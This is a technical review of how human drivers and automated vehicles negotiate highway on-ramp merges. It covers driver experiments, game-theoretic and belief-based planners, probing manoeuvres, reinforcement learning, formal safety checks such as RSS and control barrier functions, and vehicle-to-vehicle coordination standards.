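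The starting conditions largely decided who went first. In five of the ten uneven combinations, the same driver went first in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth there was one exception, and in the other four the same driver went first in a large majority of trials. Only the perfectly even start produced an almost equal split. Leaving out a small and statistically insignificant bias to one side, the fitted formula for the odds that a driver goes first is e^(1.15h − 3.41Δv), where h is that driver's projected headway in metres and Δv is that driver's speed advantage in metres per second. Each extra metre of headway roughly triples the odds. A driver who is projected to arrive level but is 0.8 m/s slower has odds of about 15 to 1 of going first, or a 94 percent chance.

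The slower driver usually goes first. If two vehicles would arrive at the same moment, the faster one must start farther back, by about 4 m over the five-second approach, and people seem to yield to whoever is visibly in front. The entering car in the reference merge is also slower than the mainline car it will meet and starts ahead of it, but there the speed difference is 50 km/h instead of 3 km/h, and the mainline driver has priority.

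Siebinga and colleagues also measured how long each pair took to leave the collision course after gaining control. The median time was longest for even starts, nearly as long when the drivers differed only in speed, and shortest when they differed only in projected headway. In the fitted model, an even start takes about 1.6 seconds to resolve, compared with 0.6 seconds when the driver who goes first has a 4 m advantage at equal speed. At 100 km/h on a real ramp, a car would use up 28 m of lane in that extra second.

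The drivers pressed a pedal to a certain level, held it and changed it only at a few moments, so a graph of their speed looks like straight lines joined at sharp corners. Many acted as soon as they left the tunnel, and usually one accelerated while the other slowed. Both had apparently expected the same order before either could act. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers settle for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working. This is evidence against the many driver models, and planners for automated vehicles, that assume people constantly optimise their speed.

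Twenty-eight trials (2.8 percent) ended in a collision. Twelve of these were among the 270 trials in which the vehicles would have arrived at exactly the same time, a collision rate about twice that of the other trials. The counts are too small to give this difference much weight, but it is consistent with the longer resolution times. The overall rate can't be applied to real roads, where a collision has worse consequences than a 20-second delay.

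### A model built on motion as a signal

Drivers can't know each other's plans, only how the other vehicle moves. In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink treat this movement as communication, along with explicit signals such as indicators or the horn. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), they describe an example recorded on a German highway. The entering car was ahead of the mainline car but much slower. It accelerated while the mainline car slowed, which settled that it would go first. The mainline driver then stopped slowing, and the entering driver kept accelerating to preserve the gap.

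A model of the Delft trials gives each simulated driver a plan, a belief about the other vehicle, a perceived risk and two thresholds. The plan is a single constant acceleration for the next six seconds. The driver chooses it by minimising the sum of (v − v_d)² + a² over that time, where v is the speed, v_d the desired speed and a the acceleration. This formula penalises departing from the desired speed and accelerating or braking hard, but it has no term for collisions.

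The belief is a set of probability distributions for the other vehicle's position at each quarter-second of the same six seconds. Their centres depend on the other vehicle's current position, its speed (which the simulated driver perceives with some error) and its average acceleration over the past four seconds. The distributions are wider if that acceleration has varied. Perceived risk is the probability, under this belief, that the planned path leads to a collision.

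When the perceived risk rises above the upper threshold, the simulated driver looks for a new constant acceleration that reduces it. When the risk has stayed below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns to the desired speed. Otherwise the driver holds the pedal still, which produces the straight lines and corners seen in the experiment. The thresholds differ between drivers and shift slightly with position and speed, so the driver who is behind tends to act first.

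This explains how one driver can do more of the adjusting than the other without the two agreeing on it. The driver with the lower threshold acts early, which reduces the risk for both, so the other may never have to act. In one of the nine pairs, one driver did nearly all the adjusting while the other barely touched the pedals, and the model reproduced this.

The model also implies that steady motion is a clearer signal than changing motion, because varying acceleration makes the other driver less certain about what the car will do. An automated vehicle that makes many small corrections might therefore be harder to interpret than a human who holds the pedal steady, but the experiment did not test that.

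Siebinga and colleagues ran 990 simulated trials to match the human ones. The simulated drivers collided 29 times, compared with 28 for the human drivers. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 m in the simulation and 4.5 m in the experiment, and the model broadly matched the experiment on who went first. However, speed had a weaker effect in the simulation, where drivers yielded to a slower vehicle in front less consistently than people did. The model was also poor at predicting which pairs left large or small gaps, because the gaps varied so much between trials of the same pair.

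The close match in collisions is only limited evidence for the model, because Siebinga and colleagues estimated each driver's thresholds from the first second of that driver's own trials and adjusted some other settings by hand to fit the data. The final order and the gaps partly test the model, since they come after that first second, but nobody has yet shown that it works for drivers or roads it wasn't fitted to.

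One of its failures occurred in two of the ten simulated trials of one combination. One driver first accelerated, so the other began to brake, but then the first driver changed strategy and braked as well. If two level vehicles brake equally hard, they stay level, and the conflict remains as they slow down. The only safe way out was for the first driver to stop completely. The human drivers had similar misunderstandings, but theirs ended in a collision or a smaller change of speed, and none of them stopped completely. On an acceleration lane, this kind of mutual braking would leave the entering vehicle too slow to merge.

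The experiment leaves out much of a real merge. Participants watched from above, which makes speeds easier to judge than a mirror does. Nobody steered, and no third vehicle constrained either driver. Each person faced the same opponent 110 times and could learn their habits. The average gap of 4.5 m takes less than half a second to cover at 36 km/h, and drivers might want far more room at highway speed. The biggest difference is probably that the experiment had no priority rule, which on a highway gives the entering driver a reason to yield even when ahead. The results are better evidence of how two people coordinate than of which one would go first on a highway.

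### Do people treat a recognisable automated vehicle differently?

People may read the same movement differently if they know a computer is driving. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews several field tests of this. In one, drivers behaved differently behind an automated car only when they could recognise it as automated. In another, 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones, although their car-following behaviour did not differ significantly. An analysis of road recordings also found shorter and less variable headways behind automated vehicles.

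If those tendencies hold at ramps, more people would merge closely in front of an automated vehicle on the mainline, and human drivers would leave less room behind it for others to enter. None of these tests covers an automated vehicle on the ramp that needs a human driver to let it in. Drivers might make room for it because they expect it to be cautious, or close the gap because they expect it to wait.

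Chung and colleagues analysed 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's vehicles in US cities. They used an algorithm to sort the vehicles into two groups by how they moved, and called the groups cooperative and defective. A larger share of automated than human-driven vehicles fell into the cooperative group, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in ahead of them. "Cooperative" roughly means gentle. The measures include peak acceleration, variation in speed and the angle at which a vehicle crosses the lane line, so a vehicle could score well on them without making any extra room.

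They also estimated what each driver stood to gain from cooperating. The result was a social dilemma in about 4 percent of cases for the vehicle changing lanes and 11 percent for the one behind. In a social dilemma, both drivers would do best by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Most were either Stag Hunts, where the only reason not to cooperate is the fear that the other driver won't, or Prisoner's Dilemmas, where a driver can also gain by taking advantage of one who does.

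Chung and colleagues warn that the recordings contain inaccuracies and present their work more as a method than as a set of findings about traffic. They included only lane changes below 90 km/h and did not analyse on-ramps separately. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise and tend to drive gently, so a human driver near one may be reacting to its appearance or to its driving. The field test in which recognition affected drivers' behaviour separates the two, but it studied drivers following a car rather than drivers deciding whether to let one in.

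## Can an automated vehicle merge with its own sensors alone?

An automated vehicle without a radio link settles who goes first the way a human driver does, by measuring how other vehicles move and by moving in ways their drivers will notice. In light traffic it rarely needs to negotiate, because gaps long enough to enter without anyone's help are common. In dense traffic it may be able to merge only if its planner accounts for how mainline drivers will react to it.

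### Why predicting first and planning second fails

In the simplest design, software predicts where each nearby vehicle will be over the next few seconds, and the planner then looks for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. The predictions don't depend on what the merging car does.

Predictions also become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose each mainline driver may speed up or slow down by up to 1 m/s². After t seconds, a vehicle could be t²/2 metres ahead of or behind its expected position. In the 51 m gap of the reference traffic, the car in front may have dropped back that far and the car behind may have moved up that far, so the gap may have shrunk by t² metres. After 6.8 seconds, it could be shorter than a five-metre car. The reference car needs 9.3 seconds to reach mainline speed, so a planner that requires a path certain to be clear finds none, and the car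 slows down or stops.

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described this as the "freezing robot" problem, for a robot moving through a crowd. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops, although a workable path usually exists. They argued that this happens because the planner's forecasts ignore the robot's effect on people, and so miss the room people in a crowd make for each other. In their view, prediction errors have little to do with it.

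The same holds on a ramp. In the earlier example of a lane where every headway is two seconds, a perfect forecast contains no gap that the car would accept. The car therefore stays in its lane, nobody makes room for it, and the forecast appears to be right. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also argues that perfect predictions wouldn't prevent freezing. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) studies the extreme case, where the gap is shorter than the merging car.

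Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested whether modelling cooperation helps a robot cross 6 m of a university cafeteria through the lunchtime crowd. They completed 488 runs using four planners and a human with a remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled it. At around one person per square metre, the best planner performed about as well as the human. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced the crowd. Pedestrians can also stop within a step, unlike drivers at 100 km/h, so the experiment is better evidence of why planners freeze than of how drivers will behave.

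### The merge as a game

Suppose a merging car and a mainline car are about to reach the same stretch of lane at the same time. The merging car can go ahead or drop behind, and the mainline driver can make room or hold speed. The table gives each side's loss in seconds, with the merging car's first. The mainline driver loses 0.6 seconds by making room, as in the earlier example. The merging car loses three seconds by dropping behind, or five if the mainline driver has slowed down too. If neither gives way, each loses the equivalent of 20 seconds, which represents hard braking and the risk of a crash.

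| | Mainline driver makes room | Mainline driver holds speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging car goes ahead | 0 / 0.6 | 20 / 20 |
| Merging car drops behind | 5 / 0.6 | 3 / 0 |

If the merging car goes ahead and the mainline driver makes room, neither can do better by changing only their own choice. The same is true if the merging car drops behind and the mainline driver holds speed. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes merging as an anti-coordination task because the two vehicles resolve the conflict by taking opposite roles.

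The numbers don't determine which equilibrium the two will reach. The mainline driver has legal priority, but courtesy often favours the merging car, and in the Delft trials, where nobody had priority, the vehicle visibly in front usually went first. A planner that can't tell which custom the other driver is following has to work with a probability p that the driver will make room. The merging car's average penalty is then 20(1 − p) seconds for going ahead and 5p + 3(1 − p) seconds for dropping behind, so going ahead is better once p exceeds 77 percent. If a conflict counts as 100 seconds instead of 20, the threshold rises to 95 percent.

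In another equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The merging car goes ahead 3 percent of the time and the mainline driver makes room 77 percent of the time, so both yield in about three quarters of encounters. This resembles the mutual braking that occasionally appeared in the Delft simulations.

Researchers have modelled merging as a game since at least 1999, when Kita published what Siebinga and colleagues call the first game-theoretic model of human merging. Siebinga and colleagues object that such models assume drivers always maximise their own payoff and can't communicate, and that most allow only a few discrete actions. A model that gives each driver two choices can predict who goes first but not how hard anyone brakes. It is still useful for planning because it shows how much certainty is needed before the car commits to merging.

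### Planning with the other driver's reaction

The first remedy for freezing is to predict a separate reaction to each manoeuvre the car might make. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues assumed that a human driver picks the actions that score highest on a reward function, a formula they estimated from recordings of human driving. For each path the car might take, their software computed the human's best response, then chose the path that scored highest on the car's own reward function given that response.

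The car merged behind the human driver when its planner treated the human as a moving obstacle, and ahead when the planner anticipated the human's braking. The optimisation also produced tactics nobody had programmed, such as blocking two lanes to make the human move to a third. The user study suggested that the car could get human drivers to react as planned.

People differ in how much they care about someone else's delay. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) describes this with a single angle φ, which psychologists call social value orientation. A driver maximises cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other driver's reward. The angle is about 0° for an egoistic driver, 45° for a prosocial one, 90° for an altruistic one and −45° for a competitive one, who tries to come out ahead of the other driver.

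In the table, a mainline driver who makes room loses 0.6 seconds and saves the merging car three seconds. The driver therefore makes room if 3 sin(φ) is greater than 0.6 cos(φ), which is true when φ is above 11°. If making room delayed the driver by four seconds, φ would have to be above 53°. Even a mildly considerate driver will therefore ease off the accelerator to let a car merge, but few will brake hard.

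The planner computes the path that each of several angles would produce and gives more weight to the angles whose paths match the observed motion. Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. Compared with a model that treated other vehicles as obstacles keeping to their lanes, modeling the merge as a game between purely egoistic drivers reduced the mean squared position error by 5 percent. Using the best fixed angle for each encounter reduced it by 18 percent, and updating the angle during the encounter reduced it by 25 percent. Because this measure squares the errors, a 25 percent reduction shortens the typical miss by only about 13 percent.

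Merging drivers scored as more competitive than other drivers, but possibly only because their lane was ending. In one recorded merge, the mainline driver gave no room at two seconds but dropped back at five, so the angle is a better measure of behaviour in the moment than of a lasting trait. The estimates were also vague until the two vehicles began to affect each other, which can happen late on a ramp.

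### Estimating whether the other driver will yield

Other planners treat the driver's intention as unobservable and keep a probability for each possible intention. These probabilities together are called a belief, and the general method is called a partially observable Markov decision process. *A Belief State Planner for Interactive Merge Maneuvers in Congested Traffic* (Hubmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) applies this kind of planning to merges in congestion.

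Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, give a clear example of how the belief changes. Their planner assumes that each mainline driver is either a leader, who intends to proceed and expects others to yield, or a follower, who intends to yield and plans for the worst the other vehicle might do. At every step, the planner predicts the vehicle's next position under both roles and compares each prediction with what the vehicle did. The new probability of yielding is

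P(yield) × L(yield) / [P(yield) × L(yield) + P(proceed) × L(proceed)],

where L is the likelihood of the observed motion under each role. It follows a bell curve, so it falls quickly as the prediction error grows.

Suppose a driver who is yielding would slow by 1 m/s every second, and one who is proceeding would hold speed. The sensors measure the car slowing by 0.7 m/s every second, with a typical error of 0.5 m/s. Each second of observation then multiplies the odds that the driver is yielding by about 2.2. Starting from 50 percent, the probability of yielding rises to 69 percent after one second, 83 percent after two and 96 percent after four.

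In the game above, the merging car could go ahead after two seconds if a conflict counted as a loss of 20 seconds, but it would have to wait four seconds if a conflict counted as a loss of 100. After 3.4 seconds, the reference car in a 100 m lane can no longer stop before the lane ends, so four seconds is too long to wait. A longer lane or an earlier view of the mainline would give the car enough time.

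Liu and colleagues' planner compares 162 possible paths for the merging car, including ones that abandon a lane change halfway. It models the car's interaction with each of up to three mainline vehicles as a separate two-player game, because a single game among all of them takes too long to compute. It accepts a path only if the estimated probability of staying safe is at least 90 percent, then carries out the first step and plans again.

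In one test, a planner controlled the merging car in 198 merges recorded on US Highway 101 between 7:50 and 8:20 in the morning, as congestion was building. Every other vehicle repeated its recorded movements. The car merged in 193 cases, failed to merge in four and collided in one. One collision in 198 merges would be far too many on a real road, but the recorded vehicles couldn't brake for the car, and a real driver might have avoided the crash. The recordings also made some merges easier, because some drivers had already made room for the human driver the planner replaced.

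The method assumes that a driver's role stays the same throughout the merge, but it may change. In Schwarting and colleagues' example, the driver refused to make room at first and dropped back three seconds later. A planner can allow for this by giving each role a small chance of switching at every step, but it then takes longer to reach a confident estimate of the driver's role.

### Probing with small movements

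An automated car that only watches a mainline driver may learn little, because a driver with no reason to react will hold speed whether courteous or not. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car made movements that would reveal the other driver's style or level of attention, which worked significantly better than passive observation. Engineers call this dual control because the same movement advances the car and gathers information.

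In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated car on a ramp accelerated briefly after 0.6 seconds to test how the other driver would respond. The other vehicle yielded, and the software's estimate quickly settled on a cautious driver. The car then merged in front, while planners that didn't probe in this way chose to merge behind. Probing takes a lot of computation, so the software used it for only 8.6 percent of the manoeuvre and then switched to a simpler method. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) reports much the same sequence, with the test acceleration at 0.8 seconds, and uses a neural network to speed up the planning.

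An automated vehicle can misjudge a driver if it relies on the driver's first reaction to a probing movement. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a planner that estimates how likely a driver is to be aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and picks the movements that should reduce the uncertainty most. In the paper's example, the first probe raised the estimated probability that the driver was aggressive, the driver's response shifted the estimate towards neutral, and the driver yielded only after further probing.

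Probing has also worked outside simulation. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2025) tested it with one-tenth-scale cars in an indoor laboratory. Two traffic cars followed too closely for anyone to merge between them. In each trial one of them, chosen at random, was "friendly", and a person widened the gap in front of it if the merging car tried to enter there. The merging car had about 15 m to find out which car was friendly. Both probing planners merged in all 12 of their trials, while the planner without probing merged in seven. The faster of the two probing planners needed 4.3 m on average, and all the planners kept similar distances from the traffic. Every trial included a friendly car, so the experiment did not test merging when no driver would yield.

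The most informative comparison for ramps is by Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. Their planner samples many possible manoeuvres. For each one, a neural network trained on recorded driving generates several ways in which the surrounding traffic might respond, step by step, much as a language model generates words. The planner scores every manoeuvre by its progress and its collision risk across those responses. A movement that would make the other driver's intention clear lowers the estimated risk, so the planner chooses probing movements without a separate instruction to probe. The researchers ran 20 simulated on-ramp merges with each of five planners, which all used the same network:

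| How the planner treats other drivers | Collisions in 20 merges | Average time to merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts first, plans second | 2 | 11.5 s |
| Predicts reactions only to its previous plan | 5 | 7.8 s |
| Predicts one most likely reaction to each manoeuvre | 4 | 7.5 s |
| Predicts several reactions with fixed probabilities | 3 | 9.1 s |
| Predicts several reactions and updates their probabilities | 0 | 8.3 s |

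The predict-first planner was the slowest and still had two collisions. Planners that allowed for reactions but didn't update their estimates merged faster but crashed more often, because they overestimated how readily drivers would yield. The probing planner had no collisions, but with only 20 merges per planner, that is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent. It also averaged just 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), so the test resembles a crawling queue more than the reference merge.

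In a related test of merging into an occupied adjacent lane, the probing planner succeeded 75 percent of the time and the predict-first planner 37.5 percent. Several of the published percentages fit 16 runs, not the stated 20, which makes the sample even smaller but matters little for the ranking.

### Learning from trial and error or from human driving

Planning ahead with a detailed model of other drivers takes so much computation that it works only over short periods or with a few vehicles, according to *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019). Reinforcement learning moves that computation into training. A neural network drives through many simulated merges, receives a numerical reward based on what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. The network learns how drivers react from the simulated traffic, so nobody has to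 write this down for it.

The reward determines how much risk the network will take. Suppose a merge earns 1 point, a collision loses 10, and a reward shrinks by 1 percent per second of delay. Waiting ten seconds for a perfectly safe gap earns 0.904 points. Merging at once with a collision probability of p earns an average of 1 − 11p points, which is more whenever p is below 0.87 percent. A network trained this way will therefore risk nearly one crash per 100 merges to save ten seconds. If a collision loses 1,000 points, the limit falls to about one in 10,000. But the network will then have few successes that outweigh its early crashes, and may learn never to merge.

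*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) adds a reward for getting from the ramp to a stable position on the mainline. Each simulated driver gets one of three driving styles at random, and the researchers test each method in ten runs of 100 merges. They trained at medium density and tested at other densities on a plain two-lane road, but they trained and tested only at medium density on the ramp, so success there would be little evidence that a method can merge in denser rush-hour traffic.

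Simulations of this size also can't establish that a system is safe enough for the road. Even if 1,000 merges passed without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a commuter who merges 500 times a year would crash more than once a year on average.

End-to-end driving replaces the separate steps of detecting, predicting and planning with one neural network, which turns camera images into a path or into steering and acceleration. Developers train it mainly on recordings of human drivers. Tesla's driver-supervised system, which merges from on-ramps, works broadly this way. The network can learn habits that are hard to write as rules, such as how drivers drift towards the lane line to ask for room.

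A network trained on recordings of ordinary human driving has few examples of what to do when no gap opens at a ramp. Drivers seldom brake hard, swerve or stop at the end of the lane, as the National Academies' video samples showed, so the recordings contain thousands of successful merges for each failed one. Developers can add simulated failures, but the training then depends again on how the simulated drivers behave. An end-to-end network also doesn't necessarily produce an explicit probability that the other driver will yield, so engineers may find it hard to tell whether it merged because that driver slowed or because drivers in the training data usually did.

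### Rules that check every plan

A separate safety check can catch some mistakes by any of these planners. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed the best-known set of rules in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule forbids cutting in recklessly, and another holds that right of way is given, not taken. The minimum distance between two vehicles in a lane is

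d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the response time of the rear one. The formula assumes that the rear vehicle accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at no less than b_r, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than b_f. The rear vehicle can then always stop without hitting the front one.

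Suppose the vehicle in front may brake at 8 m/s². At 100 km/h, an automated car that responds in 0.5 seconds without accelerating and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 30 m to the vehicle ahead. A human driver might take one second to respond, accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second and then brake at only 4 m/s², which requires a gap of 91 m. An automated car that merges in front of a human driver and leaves both gaps needs a headway of 4.7 seconds between the vehicles ahead of and behind it. At the reference flow, about 9 percent of random headways are at least that long, which is an average of one every 21 seconds.

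If the check assumes instead that the human holds speed for one second and then brakes as hard as the car in front, the required distance behind shrinks to 28 m and the required headway to 2.4 seconds, which about 29 percent of random headways meet. The guarantee is mathematically valid in both cases, but it holds only if the assumptions about the human driver are true. Cautious assumptions bring back the freezing problem, while optimistic ones leave the merging car exposed to a driver who reacts slowly.

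A control barrier function is a safety check that acts continuously. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the car is safe, and require that h never fall faster than a rate proportional to its current value. For following another vehicle, h can be the distance d minus a time margin T multiplied by the car's speed v. The requirement then limits the car's acceleration to

(v_f − v + α(d − Tv))/T,

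where α sets how quickly the car may approach the limit.

For a car at 100 km/h behind one at 90 km/h, with T at one second and α at 0.5 per second, the acceleration limit at a gap of 40 m is 3.3 m/s², which allows almost any command from the planner. At 30 m, the limit is −1.7 m/s², so the car must brake at least that hard. Software compares the planner's command with the limit many times a second and changes it only when it exceeds the limit. The guarantee fails if the car needs to brake harder than its tyres allow.

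For the vehicle behind, the same condition depends on that driver's acceleration, not the merging car's. The software can keep the merging car from hitting the one in front, but with this choice of h it has to assume what the driver behind will do.

A planner that expects cooperation can be combined with a safety check. *EPSILON* (2021) describes a planner that simulates how several surrounding vehicles would respond and has a separate safety mechanism. Its developers tested it on real roads, including during lane changes in slow, dense traffic. With this combination, the car can approach the lane line and wait for a response, while the check prevents it from crossing until the gap is long enough.

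### How far the results carry over to real ramps

Simulated drivers may yield more readily than real ones. Knaup and colleagues guaranteed one friendly driver per trial, and a planner trained or tuned in such accommodating traffic will plan as if real drivers yield as readily. On the Dutch on-ramps, mainline drivers made room only occasionally, though that was in free-flowing traffic. Drivers may cooperate more in a queue, but nobody has good figures for how often they let in a recognisable automated vehicle.

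A merging planner can be tested with drivers across the whole range of willingness to yield. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) ran 50 forced merges at each of four probabilities of yielding, including zero, and merging took less time on average when drivers were more willing to yield. Recorded traffic provides a different check because it can't respond to the car. *Bench4Merge* (2024), a benchmark for merging in dense traffic, aims for simulated vehicles that interact more realistically. A planner that succeeds with both unresponsive traffic and responsive drivers probably doesn't depend on a particular habit of yielding, but it still has to work with real drivers.

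Probing might startle drivers. A planner can select actions that make people brake, as the one in Sadigh and colleagues' car did, and a sudden swerve towards the lane line could make a driver brake hard and set off a chain of braking behind. A small probe avoids this but may go unnoticed. An extra 1 m/s² for half a second makes the car only 1.8 km/h faster and puts it 12 cm further forward, which a driver 30 m behind would hardly see. Keeping it up for three seconds gains 4.5 m and 11 km/h, but takes most of the 3.4 seconds before the car reaches the last point where it can still stop within a 100 m lane.

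Signals that human drivers know should help. Liu and colleagues assume that the merging car switches on its indicator and moves towards the lane marking before it starts to negotiate. Developers can also program the car to give weight to the other driver's delay, using the angle that Schwarting and colleagues estimate for humans. That discourages the car from forcing its way in, but a nervous driver may still overreact to a gentle attempt to merge.

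Caution is also risky at highway speed, because a car that hesitates on the acceleration lane loses the speed it needs to merge. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving automated vehicles in California, in 57 percent of which a human driver hit the automated vehicle from behind. They blame many of these crashes on unexpected behaviour, but rear-end crashes are also common among human drivers, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that caution caused them.

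Caution has much smaller drawbacks while the car is still on the ramp. This favours planners that estimate other drivers' intentions and choose a gap before the acceleration lane starts, wherever the view allows it.

The experiments with the clearest results took place at low speed, in a simulated queue at 9 km/h or with model cars, and Liu and colleagues' recordings come from a traffic jam as it formed. At those speeds, a car can stop within a few metres and try again with the next driver. In the reference merge on a 193 m lane, the car has 6.5 seconds before it is too late to stop. The four seconds of observation in the earlier example would take up most of that time, leaving hardly any to try a second driver if the first refuses.

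## What does communication between vehicles add when only some have it?

Radio reaches past barriers and hills, so connected vehicles could set their merging order while the ramp still blocks their view of each other. Most schemes use one layer to choose the order in which vehicles pass the merge and another to compute speeds that bring each vehicle there on time. Researchers have tested these schemes mostly in simulation, and often with a radio in every vehicle.

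### Choosing the order

The simplest rule for ordering vehicles is first in, first out, where vehicles pass the merge in the order they cross a boundary some distance upstream. A similar rule, virtual mapping, ranks vehicles by their distance to the merge point. In *A Hierarchical Model-Based Optimization Control Approach for Cooperative Merging*, Chen, van Arem and colleagues (2020) contrast such rules with optimisation, which predicts how the merge would unfold under several orders and picks the best one.

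In the reference merge, suppose the ramp car is 193 m from the merge point when it starts to accelerate, so it arrives 9.3 seconds later at 100 km/h. The mainline cars are two seconds apart. Car A is 217 m from the merge point and arrives after 7.8 seconds, and car B is 272 m away and arrives after 9.8 seconds. If vehicles must arrive at least 1.5 seconds apart, three orders are plausible:

| Place of the ramp car | Delay to the ramp car | Mainline cars delayed | Total mainline delay |
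| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead of A | none | 6 | 10.5 s |
| Between A and B | none | 2 | 1.5 s |
| Behind B | 2 s | 2 | 1.5 s |

Ranking by distance puts the ramp car first because it is nearer to the merge point than car A, but this is the worst of the three orders. First in, first out gives the same result if the boundary is 193 m upstream on both roads. Neither rule accounts for car A travelling twice as fast.

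Comparing every possible merging order is easy for one ramp vehicle but quickly becomes impractical as more arrive. If m mainline and n ramp vehicles keep their order within each lane, they can merge in (m + n)!/(m! n!) different orders. That is 3,003 orders for ten mainline and five ramp vehicles, and about 30 million for twenty and ten.

Chen, van Arem and Wang (2022), in *Hierarchical Optimal Maneuver Planning and Trajectory Control at On-Ramps*, compared optimisation with first in, first out in 528 simulated scenarios. Each had one car on the ramp, five in the nearest mainline lane and four in the next lane. A roadside unit, a fixed radio that here also did the computing, controlled all ten connected cars. The unit planned 50 seconds ahead and chose the merging order that would cause the least braking by the last car in each mainline lane, because that braking spreads to the traffic behind.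 It could also have one mainline car change lanes.

This braking was 39 percent lower on average than with first in, first out, and between 11 and 91 percent lower in individual scenarios. First in, first out put the ramp car behind the same mainline car every time, while the optimiser often let it accelerate for a few seconds and take a place farther forward. When the second lane had an unusually large gap, the optimiser moved a mainline car into that lane in 109 of 168 scenarios.

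In the one scenario that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, braking fell by 38 percent but average speed rose by only 0.4 percent. The simulated cars followed each other at gaps of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, or roughly 2,500 to 4,300 vehicles per hour in a lane. Human drivers can't sustain such flows, so the 39 percent applies to a highway where every car is automated and connected.

### Making room on time

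In the example's best order, car B has to arrive one second late. Many schemes create this delay with a virtual lead vehicle, a copy of the ramp car that B's software places in B's own lane. B's ordinary car-following software then follows the copy as if it were a real car.

The copy works better if it travels at 100 km/h and reaches the merge point at the same moment as the ramp car. A copy with the ramp car's current position and speed would make B brake hard, because B would be closing on a car doing 50 km/h. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HCOMC*, criticise earlier virtual-vehicle methods for ignoring such differences in speed. The 100 km/h copy starts 258 m from the merge point and only 14 m ahead of B. A 1.5-second headway is 42 m, so B has to drop back 28 m.

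If B slows at a steady rate a for half of the available time T and speeds up at the same rate for the other half, it drops back by aT²/4. With all 10.8 seconds available, B needs a rate of only 0.95 m/s², and its speed never falls below about 81 km/h. With five seconds, it needs 4.4 m/s², which is hard braking. Halving the available time quadruples the required braking rate, which is the main reason to send the message early.

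The copy only has to guide B until the ramp car moves over. *A Flexible Strategy for Efficient Merging Maneuvers of Connected Automated Vehicles* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the merging car and its two future neighbours plan their accelerations together and revise the plan as they go. The plan balances gap errors, speed differences, hard acceleration and time spent on the acceleration lane. In one simulation, all three cars were travelling at 108 km/h with 14 m gaps, while the preferred gap was 32 m. The two rear cars slowed, and the merging car began to move over after 3.9 seconds.

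The merging car didn't wait for the full 32 m. The gap it would accept shrank steadily from one second at the start of the 300 m acceleration lane to a quarter of a second at the end, much as a human driver's critical gap does. But the car started at the mainline speed, so the simulation left out the hardest part of the reference merge.

A chosen merging order can also turn out to be impossible, for example because a car ahead brakes. In the 2020 scheme by Chen, van Arem and colleagues, the layer that computes speeds can then reject the order. If the ramp car is still far from the end of its lane, the rejection triggers a new order. If the ramp car is near the end, it merges one place further back than planned.

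### From position broadcasts to agreements

The most basic messages broadcast a vehicle's position, speed, heading and size up to ten times a second. SAE's version is the Basic Safety Message, and its European counterpart is the Cooperative Awareness Message from the standards body ETSI. If the mainline cars send these messages, a planner on the ramp can compute the arrival times in the example above before its sensors can detect any of the cars. The planner still has to predict what the drivers will do next.

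SAE's standard J3216 sorts cooperation into four classes. In the first, vehicles share their status and what they detect. In the second, they share what they intend to do, so car B would know that the ramp car plans to enter ahead of it. In the third, one vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and the others accept or refuse. In the fourth, vehicles must follow instructions, such as orders from a road authority. The schemes in which a roadside unit controls every car assume something close to the fourth class, and drivers or carmakers may be reluctant to take orders from a merge controller.

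In 2023, SAE published J3186, a protocol for proposing and coordinating manoeuvres. ETSI finished its message for shared perception first and has been slower with its equivalent of J3186, the Manoeuvre Coordination Service, which it has described in a pre-standardisation study. Connected cars on the road mostly broadcast their position and hazard warnings, so the standards for agreeing on manoeuvres are well ahead of what these cars can do.

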